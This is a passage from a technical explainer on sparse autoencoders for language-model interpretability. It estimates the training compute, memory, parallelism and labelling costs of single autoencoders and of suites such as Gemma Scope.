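Gao and colleagues found that most latents for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, even when judged on random activations rather than only the strongest. One latent activates when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern, and it makes further breaks more likely. Another activates inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and makes the tokens that close them more likely. Holding a profanity latent at a negative value made the generated text much less profane, though the model could still copy swear words from the prompt. In GPT-4, they tended to find more complex latents, including some that respond to the same concept in several languages or to technical subjects such as algebraic rings.

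The densest latents, those active on the most tokens, were less encouraging. In each GPT-2 small autoencoder the team examined, the two densest latents tracked position in the passage and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Another, active on about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates, but its weaker activations usually looked unrelated. Some dense latents had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. The team suspects that optimisation failed in these cases and that the partner merely cancels stray activations.

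Gao et al. found that a large fraction of the random activations they examined for GPT-4 were not adequately monosemantic. They hoped that better methods, more latents and more training tokens would fix this. OpenAI added in its announcement that many latents activate with no clear pattern, that there was no good way to check interpretations, and that mapping all of a frontier model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features.

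The team also did not have enough compute to train their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, to convergence, so they left it out of the scaling law for converged autoencoders. Longer training would probably have lowered its error, and the 10% figure might then have been higher.

The 64-token passages are another limitation, because GPT-4's most interesting behaviour may depend on much longer texts. A latent that tracks the argument of an essay is unlikely to emerge from passages of about 50 words. A later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used the same method with passages of 1,024 tokens. Its autoencoder for GPT-4o has only 2.1 million latents but was trained on 136 billion tokens, or about 65,000 per latent, compared with 2,500 in the GPT-4 run.

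## How much computation does one sparse autoencoder take?

Training a sparse autoencoder takes about $12nd$ FLOPs per token, where *n* is the number of latents and *d* is the length of the activation. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication. Training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B activations from 8 billion tokens takes about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Gemma. That fraction grows quickly with the number of latents. Running Gemma to produce the activations can take three times as much compute as training the autoencoder on them.

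### Six matrix products per token

Multiplying a vector of *d* numbers by a matrix with *n* rows takes *nd* multiplications and about as many additions, or about $2nd$ FLOPs. In the three-direction example, where *d* is 2 and *n* is 3, this is about 12 FLOPs. Training involves six products of this size for each token:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by its weights to get the pre-activations.
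2. The decoder multiplies the latents' strengths by its weights to get the reconstruction.
3. The training program multiplies the reconstruction error by the strengths, which gives the gradient for the decoder's weights.
4. It multiplies the error by the decoder's weights, which gives the gradient for each latent's strength.
5. It multiplies the latents' gradients by the encoder's input, which gives the gradient for the encoder's weights.
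6. It multiplies the latents' gradients by the encoder's weights, which gives the gradient for the encoder's input. The decoder bias needs this gradient because the encoder subtracts that bias from its input.

Over $T$ tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times 2nd \times T = 12\,ndT$$

Designs that do not subtract a bias before encoding can skip the sixth product. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) counts only the first five for a linear autoencoder, which gives $10nd$ per token. Gao and colleagues subtract the bias but avoid most of the sixth product. The bias is the same for every token, so they sum the latents' gradients over the batch and multiply the result by the encoder's weights once.

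The formula assumes the program carries out every multiplication, even though most latents have a strength of zero. Skipping the zeros is one of the main ways to reduce the computation. The formula also leaves out some smaller operations. Applying ReLU or a threshold takes about *n* operations per token. The optimiser updates each weight once per batch. Even at 20 operations per weight, this adds only about $0.01nd$ operations per token with a batch of 4,096 tokens.

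An autoencoder has about $2nd$ weights, so $12nd$ is six FLOPs per weight per token. The same rule of thumb applies to language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute for training a model with $N$ parameters as $6NT$, and the compute for only running it as $2NT$. The ratio between training an autoencoder and pretraining its subject model is therefore

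$$\frac{2nd}{N} \times \frac{T_{\text{autoencoder}}}{T_{\text{pretraining}}}$$

### A worked example: Gemma 2 9B

The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token. Training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on it takes $12nd$ FLOPs per token, which is 5.6 billion. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders of this width on 8 billion tokens, using about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs per autoencoder.

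The formula is consistent with their measurements. With a well-optimised program, eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI chips, took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for an autoencoder of this width. The reported utilisation was 50.8%, meaning the chips did the required arithmetic at about half their peak speed. By the formula, one batch takes $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs, so each chip performed about 64 trillion per second. That implies a peak of 126 trillion per second, close to Google's official figure of 123 trillion.

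This close match supports the formula, but we can't tell from it whether to count five or six products, because the 45-millisecond figure is reported without a model or site. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Gemma 2 9B has 16 attention heads of 256 numbers each, so an activation at the attention site has 4,096 numbers. Five products at that site would imply a peak of 120 trillion, which fits about as well.

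At 45 milliseconds per batch, processing 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours on the eight chips. Smaller academic projects can use less hardware. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that each of its language-model autoencoders took about 24 hours on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU.

### Running and pretraining the subject model

Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters, so running it takes about 18 billion FLOPs per token, or $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs for 8 billion tokens. This is an upper limit, because the program can stop at the layer whose activations the researchers want. But even half of it is more than training the autoencoder takes. Training the autoencoder and running the model take equal computation when $12nd = 2N$, which for a full run of Gemma means a width of about 420,000. Below that width, producing the activations takes more computation than training,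 unless several autoencoders share them.

For very large subject models, this step takes substantial engineering work. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire modified software designed for serving language models to users, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines would finish in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours. A more naive program on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

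Pretraining takes far more computation than either step. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* reports that Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion, or about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs.

| Computation | FLOPs | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training the autoencoder on 8 billion tokens | $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.01% |
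| Running Gemma 2 9B on the same tokens | up to $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | up to 0.03% |
| Pretraining Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens | $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 100% |

Training the autoencoder takes much less computation than training Gemma, mainly because the autoencoder learns from a thousandth as many tokens. It also has about a tenth as many parameters, which accounts for less of the difference.

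The pretraining figure may be too low. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on these models, describes training the 9B model by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. Running the larger model, which had 27 billion parameters, once on all 8 trillion tokens would take another $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, doubling the total and halving the autoencoder's share.

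### Testing the claim of Huben et al.

For Pythia-70M, the same arithmetic supports the claim of Cunningham and colleagues that their method used "orders of magnitude less compute" than training the subject model. Their autoencoders have no decoder bias, so they need only five products per token. Tying the weights saves no multiplications. The residual stream has 512 numbers, and the largest dictionaries in their comparison of widths have eight times as many latents, or 4,096. They trained on at most 50 million activations and usually went through them no more than three times. That gives

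$$10 \times 4{,}096 \times 512 \times 150 \text{ million} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Pythia-70M was trained on 300 billion tokens (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, 2025), so its pretraining took about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Training the autoencoder took about one forty-thousandth of that. Running Pythia-70M once on the 50 million tokens adds $7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, which brings the total to about one twelve-thousandth of the pretraining computation.

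The gap is smaller when measured in hardware time. Cunningham and colleagues finished a training run in under an hour on one A40, another Nvidia GPU. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the subject models, reports 510 GPU-hours on A100s for the 70M model, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports about 530 for a model of the same size trained with the original settings. Training the language model therefore took at least 500 times as many GPU-hours as training the autoencoder. The ratio is somewhat higher in compute, because an A40 is slower than an A100.

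The two ratios differ partly because "under an hour" is only an upper limit. Training such a small autoencoder also uses a GPU inefficiently. At $10^{13}$ FLOPs per second, which an A40 can reach, the arithmetic would take about five minutes, so most of an hour-long run would go to other work, such as loading data. The claim holds by either measure, but only for one autoencoder at one site in the model.

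### What fraction of GPT-4's compute?

The runs behind Gao and colleagues' compute law for GPT-4 used roughly between a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and perhaps somewhat more at the top end. This estimate comes from the labels on the plot's compute axis, which run from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$.

The autoencoder with 16 million latents probably took a much larger fraction of pretraining compute. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's *d* nor its pretraining compute, so any estimate rests on guesses. If *d* is 10,000 and pretraining took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, dense training on 40 billion tokens would take 12 × 16 million × 10,000 × 40 billion, or about $7.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, which is 0.4% of pretraining. Gao and colleagues skip most multiplications by zero, which could reduce this to as little as 0.06%. Even 0.06% would be far beyond the last label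 on the axis.

### How the cost grows with width

If the number of tokens stays the same, twice as many latents cost twice as much. But wider autoencoders also need more tokens to converge, roughly in proportion to $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, so compute grows as

$$n \times n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

Ten times as many latents then cost about 45 times as much. Here is what this would mean for Gemma 2 9B, starting from the 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens of the worked example:

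| Latents | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 8 billion | $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.01% |
| 1.3 million | 36 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.5% |
| 13 million | 160 billion | $9.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 21% |
| 131 million | 710 billion | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 9 times as much |

Training one autoencoder with about 34 million latents would take as much compute as pretraining Gemma 2 9B. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge feared this outcome in 2022. The calculation applies a trend from GPT-4 to another model and extends it far beyond the widths that Gao and colleagues trained to convergence, so the larger figures are only rough estimates.

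In practice, researchers have increased the number of tokens more slowly than the $n^{0.65}$ trend. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for 16,384 latents, 8 billion for 131,072 and 16 billion for about a million. Each step multiplies the width by eight and the tokens by two, so the compute rises 16-fold, from $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ to $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs at the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. Following the trend would have raised it 31-fold each time. Because they were trained on fewer tokens than the trend implies, the wider autoencoders are probably further from convergence.

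### Dividing a budget between latents and training steps

With *d* and the batch size fixed, compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The same amount of compute can therefore train many latents for a few steps or fewer latents for more steps. Before training their largest autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with many combinations of latents and steps, and found the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The loss was the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, with the penalty's coefficient fixed at 5.

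The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law of compute. The best number of latents and the best number of training steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. For illustration, if the best number of latents grew as $C^{0.55}$ and the best number of steps as $C^{0.45}$, then 100 times more compute would call for about 13 times as many latents and 8 times as many steps.

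Templeton and colleagues used this analysis to choose the number of training steps for the autoencoder with 34 million latents. After keeping the learning rate fixed up to this point, they tested several rates at different compute budgets, found that the best rate fell as the budget grew, and extended that trend to the larger runs. They did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots, so outsiders cannot work out how much computation these runs took.

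This division is best only for lowering the loss. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable latents, but had little confidence that it was the best proxy. Anthropic had run a similar analysis on a four-layer transformer a month earlier, and warned that the link between the loss and the usefulness of the latents might break down at sufficient scale. The number of training steps that minimises the loss for a fixed amount of computation is also too small for the autoencoder to converge, so the analysis gives little indication of how good an autoencoder of a given width could become.

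Dead latents waste part of the budget. In a dense computation, a latent that never activates takes as many FLOPs as one that does. The three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet show how the waste grew with width:

| Latents | Dead at the end of training | Working latents | Compute per working latent, compared with no dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 times |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 times |
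| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.9 times |

Increasing the number of latents from 4.2 million to 33.6 million multiplied the computation per token by eight, but the number of working latents by only 4.3. Somewhat less computation may have been wasted than this implies, because some of the dead latents may have been useful earlier in training, and others may still activate, but rarely. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents. They also cautioned that the best division of compute might change as the total amount increases. A rising share of dead latents could contribute to such a change.

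### Memory

An autoencoder's two weight matrices hold $2nd$ numbers, and the biases and thresholds add very little. An autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 9B has 7.5 billion parameters, not far short of Gemma itself. At four bytes per number, the weights alone take up 30 gigabytes (GB).

Training needs several times more. The program stores a gradient for every weight, and the Adam optimiser normally keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. That makes four numbers per weight, including the weight itself. The program also has to hold the pre-activations of all *n* latents for every activation in the batch. With a batch of $B$ activations, the total in bytes is at least

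$$4 \times (4 \times 2nd + Bn) = 32\,nd + 4\,Bn$$

With 131,072 latents and a batch of 4,096, the weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages take 15 GB and the pre-activations take 2 GB, which fits on an A100 with 40 GB. With a million latents, they take 120 GB and 17 GB, so training would need at least four such GPUs. Lieberum and colleagues use Adam without momentum, which eliminates one of the two averages and reduces the 120 GB to 90 GB. Gao and colleagues store a fifth number per weight, a running average of the weight itself.

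With large batches, the pre-activations can take up more memory than everything else. Gao and colleagues found that pre-activations accounted for much of the memory. At their typical batch size of 131,072, storing the pre-activations of 16 million latents at four bytes each would take more than 8,000 GB.

### Splitting an autoencoder across chips

If an autoencoder doesn't fit on one chip, or would take too long to train on one, researchers have to split the work across multiple chips. They have several ways to do this for language models, but some depend on having many layers, and a sparse autoencoder has only two.

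Gao and colleagues considered pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) inapplicable to autoencoders, which have only two layers. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip, but with two layers there is almost nothing to pass along. FSDP spreads the weights over all chips and gathers each layer's weights on every chip just before using them. This saves memory if each layer is a small part of the network, but in an autoencoder one layer is half the network. Having few layers also makes it harder to keep chips computing while they exchange data, because there is seldom another layer to work on.

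Two other methods do work. In data parallelism, every chip holds the whole autoencoder and processes part of the batch. The chips then add up their gradients, one for each of the $2nd$ weights. In tensor parallelism, every chip processes the whole batch but holds only some of the latents, with their encoder rows and decoder columns. Each chip computes its latents' contribution to the reconstructions, which is $B \times d$ numbers, and the chips add up these contributions.

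For the 131,072-latent autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, the gradients take up 3.8 GB and the reconstructions of a batch of 4,096 activations only 0.06 GB. Tensor parallelism therefore combines 64 times less data in each step than data parallelism. But it requires every chip to have a copy of the whole batch, whereas in data parallelism each chip needs only its own part. Updating a narrow autoencoder is so quick that copying the activations to the chips can take longer. So Lieberum and colleagues used as much data parallelism as possible for autoencoders with 16,384 latents, and as much tensor parallelism as possible for all wider ones.

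Gao and colleagues combined the two methods and split the autoencoder with 16 million latents 512 ways. TopK makes this harder, because the *k* largest pre-activations on a token can be on any of the chips. The chips have to exchange their candidates to determine which latents are active. To limit this traffic, Gao and colleagues capped the number of candidates each chip could submit.

### Supplying the data

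An autoencoder also needs far more data per token than a language model. A language model reads each token as one whole number, which takes a few bytes. An activation from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, which take about 14,000 bytes at four bytes each. At 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations, the autoencoder reads 1.3 GB per second. Lieberum and colleagues similarly needed more than 1 GB per second from disk to keep a single training run supplied with data. Storing 8 billion activations from one site took them about 100 terabytes (TB).

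Shuffling so much data takes extra work because it does not fit in one machine's memory. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how this became a bottleneck during work on *Towards Monosemanticity*, when the team had 100 billion activations of about 1,000 bytes each, or 100 TB. At first, the team divided the shuffled output among many jobs, and each job read the entire dataset to find its share. This took hours and later days.

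In the team's later method, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the second hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but it is 100 times smaller than the original dataset. If it is still too large for one machine's memory, the jobs repeat the procedure on it. With 100 GB of memory per job, three passes are enough for 1,000 TB.

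## What does it cost to cover a whole model?

A sparse autoencoder covers one site in one layer of the subject model. Researchers need a suite of autoencoders, covering many layers and sites, to follow a computation from the first layer to the last. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B takes about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the model. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 suite, took about 15% of that pretraining compute.

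### From one autoencoder to two thousand

The compute needed to train a suite of autoencoders is the compute for one autoencoder multiplied by the number of layers, sites, widths and sparsity levels. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three sites in each, so one full set has 126. With 131,072 latents and 8 billion training tokens per autoencoder, the set takes $6.0 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or 1.4% of pretraining compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each autoencoder with different sparsity coefficients because the field has no reliable measure of which version is best. Five versions of each bring the total to about 7%.

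The rest of Gemma Scope consists of other widths and other models. Applying the formula $12ndT$ to each part, for one sparsity level, gives:

| Part of the suite | Autoencoders | Tokens for each | FLOPs in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer and site, 131,072 latents | 126 | 8 billion | $6.0 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers each, about 1 million latents | 6 | 16 billion | $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ |
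| Gemma 2 2B, every layer and site, 65,536 latents | 78 | 8 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer and site, 16,384 latents | 204 | 4 billion | $0.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Other widths at one layer, Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned 9B | 17 | mostly 8 billion | $0.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Total | 431 | | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ |

These 431 autoencoders have about 34 million latents, which matches the published figures of more than 400 autoencoders and more than 30 million latents. With all sparsity levels included, the suite has over 2,000 autoencoders, or nearly five for each of the 431.

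Most of the compute goes into the wide autoencoders. The six with about a million latents account for 30% of it, while the 204 with 16,384 latents account for only 4%.

### Checking the published totals

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb of six FLOPs per parameter per token, 20% of its training compute is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Their announcement of the suite instead gives about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which is $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

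The two figures therefore agree, and the table supports them. Multiplying its total by 4.6, the average number of sparsity levels if there are 2,000 autoencoders, gives $5.6 \times 10^{22}$. This leaves little compute for failed runs and tuning, so the published figures probably cover mainly the released autoencoders. The estimate is rough because the number of sparsity levels may vary across the suite.

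The 15% excludes the compute for distillation, which would roughly double the pretraining total and reduce the share to 7% or 8%.

Including the compute used to generate activations makes almost no difference to the totals. For a single autoencoder, running Gemma 2 9B can take three times as much compute as training the autoencoder. But in a suite, one run of the subject model can supply activations for every site, width and sparsity level. Running all the Gemma 2 models once on the tokens needed takes less than $10^{21}$ FLOPs, under 2% of the total.

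Performing $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs would take about 260,000 chip-hours at the speed Lieberum and colleagues measured on their TPUv3 chips, or nearly four years on a single group of eight. The team used many such groups, and used newer TPUv5p chips for most of the widest autoencoders.

### Storing the activations

One run of the subject model can supply the whole suite only if its activations are kept until every autoencoder has trained on them. At 8 billion tokens, the activations from a single site in Gemma 2 9B take up more than 100 TB, and those from all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models together take up about 19 petabytes (PB; 1 PB is 1,000 TB). The team stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) in total because some autoencoders needed 16 billion tokens, a few used Gemma 2 27B, and it kept a generous reserve of tokens.

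Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Generating them separately for every autoencoder would have cost far more.

Alternatively, researchers who know all their settings in advance can generate each batch once and pass it directly to all the autoencoders that need it. Lieberum and colleagues preferred to keep the data because they wanted to vary the sparsity separately from other settings and retrain autoencoders whenever they liked. They expect generating data during training to be better when disk space is limited or the disks are too slow.

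Disk speed was a problem for them too. Five runs at the same site, one for each sparsity level, would need more than 5 GB per second if each read the disk separately. The team therefore set up servers that read the activations once and keep recent batches in memory for several runs to use. Each server handles one slice of a site's data.

Wider autoencoders train more slowly, and some runs crash or pause, so the runs at a site progress at different rates. If a run falls too far behind, the servers go through the dataset again to supply the batches it missed. As a result, autoencoders that differ in sparsity may also have seen somewhat different data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth this drawback.

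### Newer suites

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers five Gemma 3 models with a total of 188 layers. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders at three sites in every layer, one for each combination of two widths and two sparsity levels, or 2,256 in total. They trained additional autoencoders with more widths and sparsity levels at four layers of each model. They also made a second version of the whole suite for the instruction-tuned models.

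McDougall and colleagues report in their announcement that they stored about 110 PB of data, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope suite, and trained over a trillion parameters. The compute is harder to establish. If each autoencoder used 8 billion tokens, like most in the first suite, the wider half of the 2,256 autoencoders alone would take about $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, one and a half times the total for the first suite.

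Alibaba has produced two suites of autoencoders for its Qwen models. One, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers every layer of seven models. The largest ordinary model has 27 billion parameters, and the largest mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, has 35 billion. To limit the number of autoencoders, the Qwen team trained them only on the residual stream and released two sparsity levels per layer.

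The other suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs and 5 to 9 billion tokens per subject model.

| Suite | Subject models | Sites per layer | Autoencoders | Estimated training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, mainly 2B and 9B | 3 | over 2,000 | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
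| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 3 | over 4,500 | over $9 \times 10^{22}$, at 8 billion tokens each |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 1 | 544 | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$, at 8 billion tokens each |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | 3 (1 for 8B) | 453 | $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ |

An autoencoder for a larger subject model does not always take more compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 30 billion parameters, but its residual stream has only 2,048 numbers, the same as Qwen3-1.7B's. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents therefore takes the same compute per token for both. The Qwen team also added autoencoders with four times as many latents for the mixture-of-experts models, to capture finer detail.

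Qwen3-Instruct SAE describes a suite that a smaller group trained on 14 GPUs. If each GPU performed 50 trillion FLOPs per second, training the whole suite would take between five and six weeks. But for Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues have so far covered only the residual stream of the first nine layers. Covering three sites in each of the 36 layers would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, more than the entire suite so far. They plan to add the remaining layers, and they list the resources needed to train and evaluate large collections as a limitation.

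### Transcoders and crosscoders

An autoencoder shows what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP uses it. A transcoder reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to reconstruct the MLP's output from a few latents, so its reconstruction error is

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}})\rVert^2$$

If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers is linear, so they can calculate how much the earlier one contributes to the later one without following the signal through the MLP's nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used this method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) to study how GPT-2 small handles "greater than" comparisons.

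A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder of the same size as an autoencoder's, so it takes about as much compute to train. McDougall and colleagues also trained versions with a skip connection, a $d \times d$ matrix that models the linear part of the MLP's computation. For a transcoder with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, this would increase the number of weights by only 1.4%.

A model may spread one feature over several layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. An autoencoder or transcoder trained on only one of those layers can then miss part of the feature. A crosscoder addresses this by using one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once.

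A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLP outputs. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained on Anthropic's models, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{m \le \ell} W_{m \to \ell}\, c_m$$

where $c_m$ holds the strengths of the latents that read layer $m$, and $W_{m \to \ell}$ is their decoder for layer $\ell$.

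The number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. With three layers, the latents of layer 1 need three decoders, those of layer 2 need two and those of layer 3 need one, which makes six. With $L$ layers there are $L(L+1)/2$, compared with $L$ for separate transcoders. The number of encoders is $L$ in both cases, so a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of latents per layer has

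$$\frac{L + L(L+1)/2}{2L} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

times as many weights. For the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio is about 11. With 131,072 latents per layer, a cross-layer transcoder would have 444 billion weights, nearly 50 times as many as Gemma itself. Dense training on 8 billion tokens would take $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, or 5% of Gemma's pretraining compute, for one width and one sparsity level.

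Memory is a greater obstacle than computation. Skipping multiplications by zero makes FLOPs grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the weights still have to be stored and updated. At 16 bytes per weight during training, the example would need about 7 TB. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 18 and 26 layers. They trained crosscoders for every model size, but on only four layers.

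Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders require significant compute up front, but found that they gave simpler and more interpretable circuits, which justified using them. McDougall and colleagues likewise found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues stress that separate transcoders for each layer can still produce useful insights.

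### Labelling the latents

No team could work out the meanings of 34 million latents by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open pipeline that uses language models to explain latents and score the explanations. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI had published prices for an early version of this pipeline, per million latents:

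| Step | Prompt tokens per latent | With GPT-4o mini | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an explanation | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Scoring by detection or fuzzing, five examples | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Scoring by simulation | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, works token by token. In detection, a language model judges only whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the latent is active on marked tokens in a passage. Detection and fuzzing both need about 30 times fewer prompt tokens than simulation. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

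Detection and fuzzing are cheaper than simulation, but they do not measure quite the same thing. The average of their scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. The open models also wrote somewhat worse explanations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The low prices are also based on very little testing. Five examples fit into one prompt, but EleutherAI's own detection experiments used 70 passages per latent, which would take 14 prompts. Scoring a million latents with 14 prompts each would cost about $36,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of $2,540. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents with the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, $5 for explanations and $45 for scores. At that rate, a million latents would cost about $93,000.

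Explaining the 34 million latents at one sparsity level of Gemma Scope, and scoring each explanation on 70 passages, would cost about $65,000 with GPT-4o mini or $1.3 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2024 prices. The 260,000 chip-hours of training would cost about $520,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. Labelling every latent can therefore cost as much as training, but researchers can avoid most of that cost by labelling only the latents they use.

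### The cost of finding every feature

Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, but it may not include every feature. Templeton and colleagues studied only one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in it. Their autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. They wrote that finding all features in all layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models".

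The earlier estimates for a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, in which compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, allow a rough test of this claim. With one autoencoder on the residual stream of each of the 42 layers, the costs relative to pretraining are:

| Latents per layer | All 42 layers |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.4% |
| 1.3 million | 20% |
| 13 million | 9 times |
| 131 million | 390 times |

Covering all layers of Gemma 2 9B with about 3.5 million latents each would take as much compute as pretraining the model. Templeton and colleagues already had 12 million working latents for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which is probably a much larger model.

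The same reasoning applies to Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose it has 50 layers and each needs 100 times as many latents as the largest autoencoder had. Compute would rise by a factor of $100^{1.65} \times 50$, or about 100,000. The claim holds if training the largest autoencoder took well over a hundred-thousandth of Sonnet's pretraining compute. Anthropic has not published either compute figure, but the much narrower autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B took ten times that share of Gemma's pretraining compute.

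The layers may not need separate latents, because the residual stream carries many features from one layer to the next, and Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the latents in Gemma Scope to overlap. But even if one set of latents served all the layers with no extra compute, training about 34 million latents would take as much compute as pretraining Gemma. Training on fewer tokens would not solve the problem, because a feature present on one token in a billion appears only about eight times in 8 billion tokens.

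The weakest part of the argument is the number of features. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of it and were unsure whether counting features was the right way to think about the problem. If wider autoencoders mostly divide the same concepts more finely, there may be no complete set to find. But if a model has tens of millions of features or more, the conclusion follows for the training methods of 2024. Templeton and colleagues called that much compute untenable and thought it could be reduced by using less compute to train each latent or by learning rare features from less data.

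## How can the cost be cut?

Training a sparse autoencoder takes about $12nd$ FLOPs per token if the program carries out every multiplication, and training a suite repeats this for many layers and sites. This amount of computation limits who can train them. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed observed in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) that most academic research relies on published autoencoders, which at the time covered only some models of up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can reduce the arithmetic, the memory or the number of training runs. Some of these savings leave the result unchanged, while others restrict what a latent can represent.

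### Skipping inactive latents

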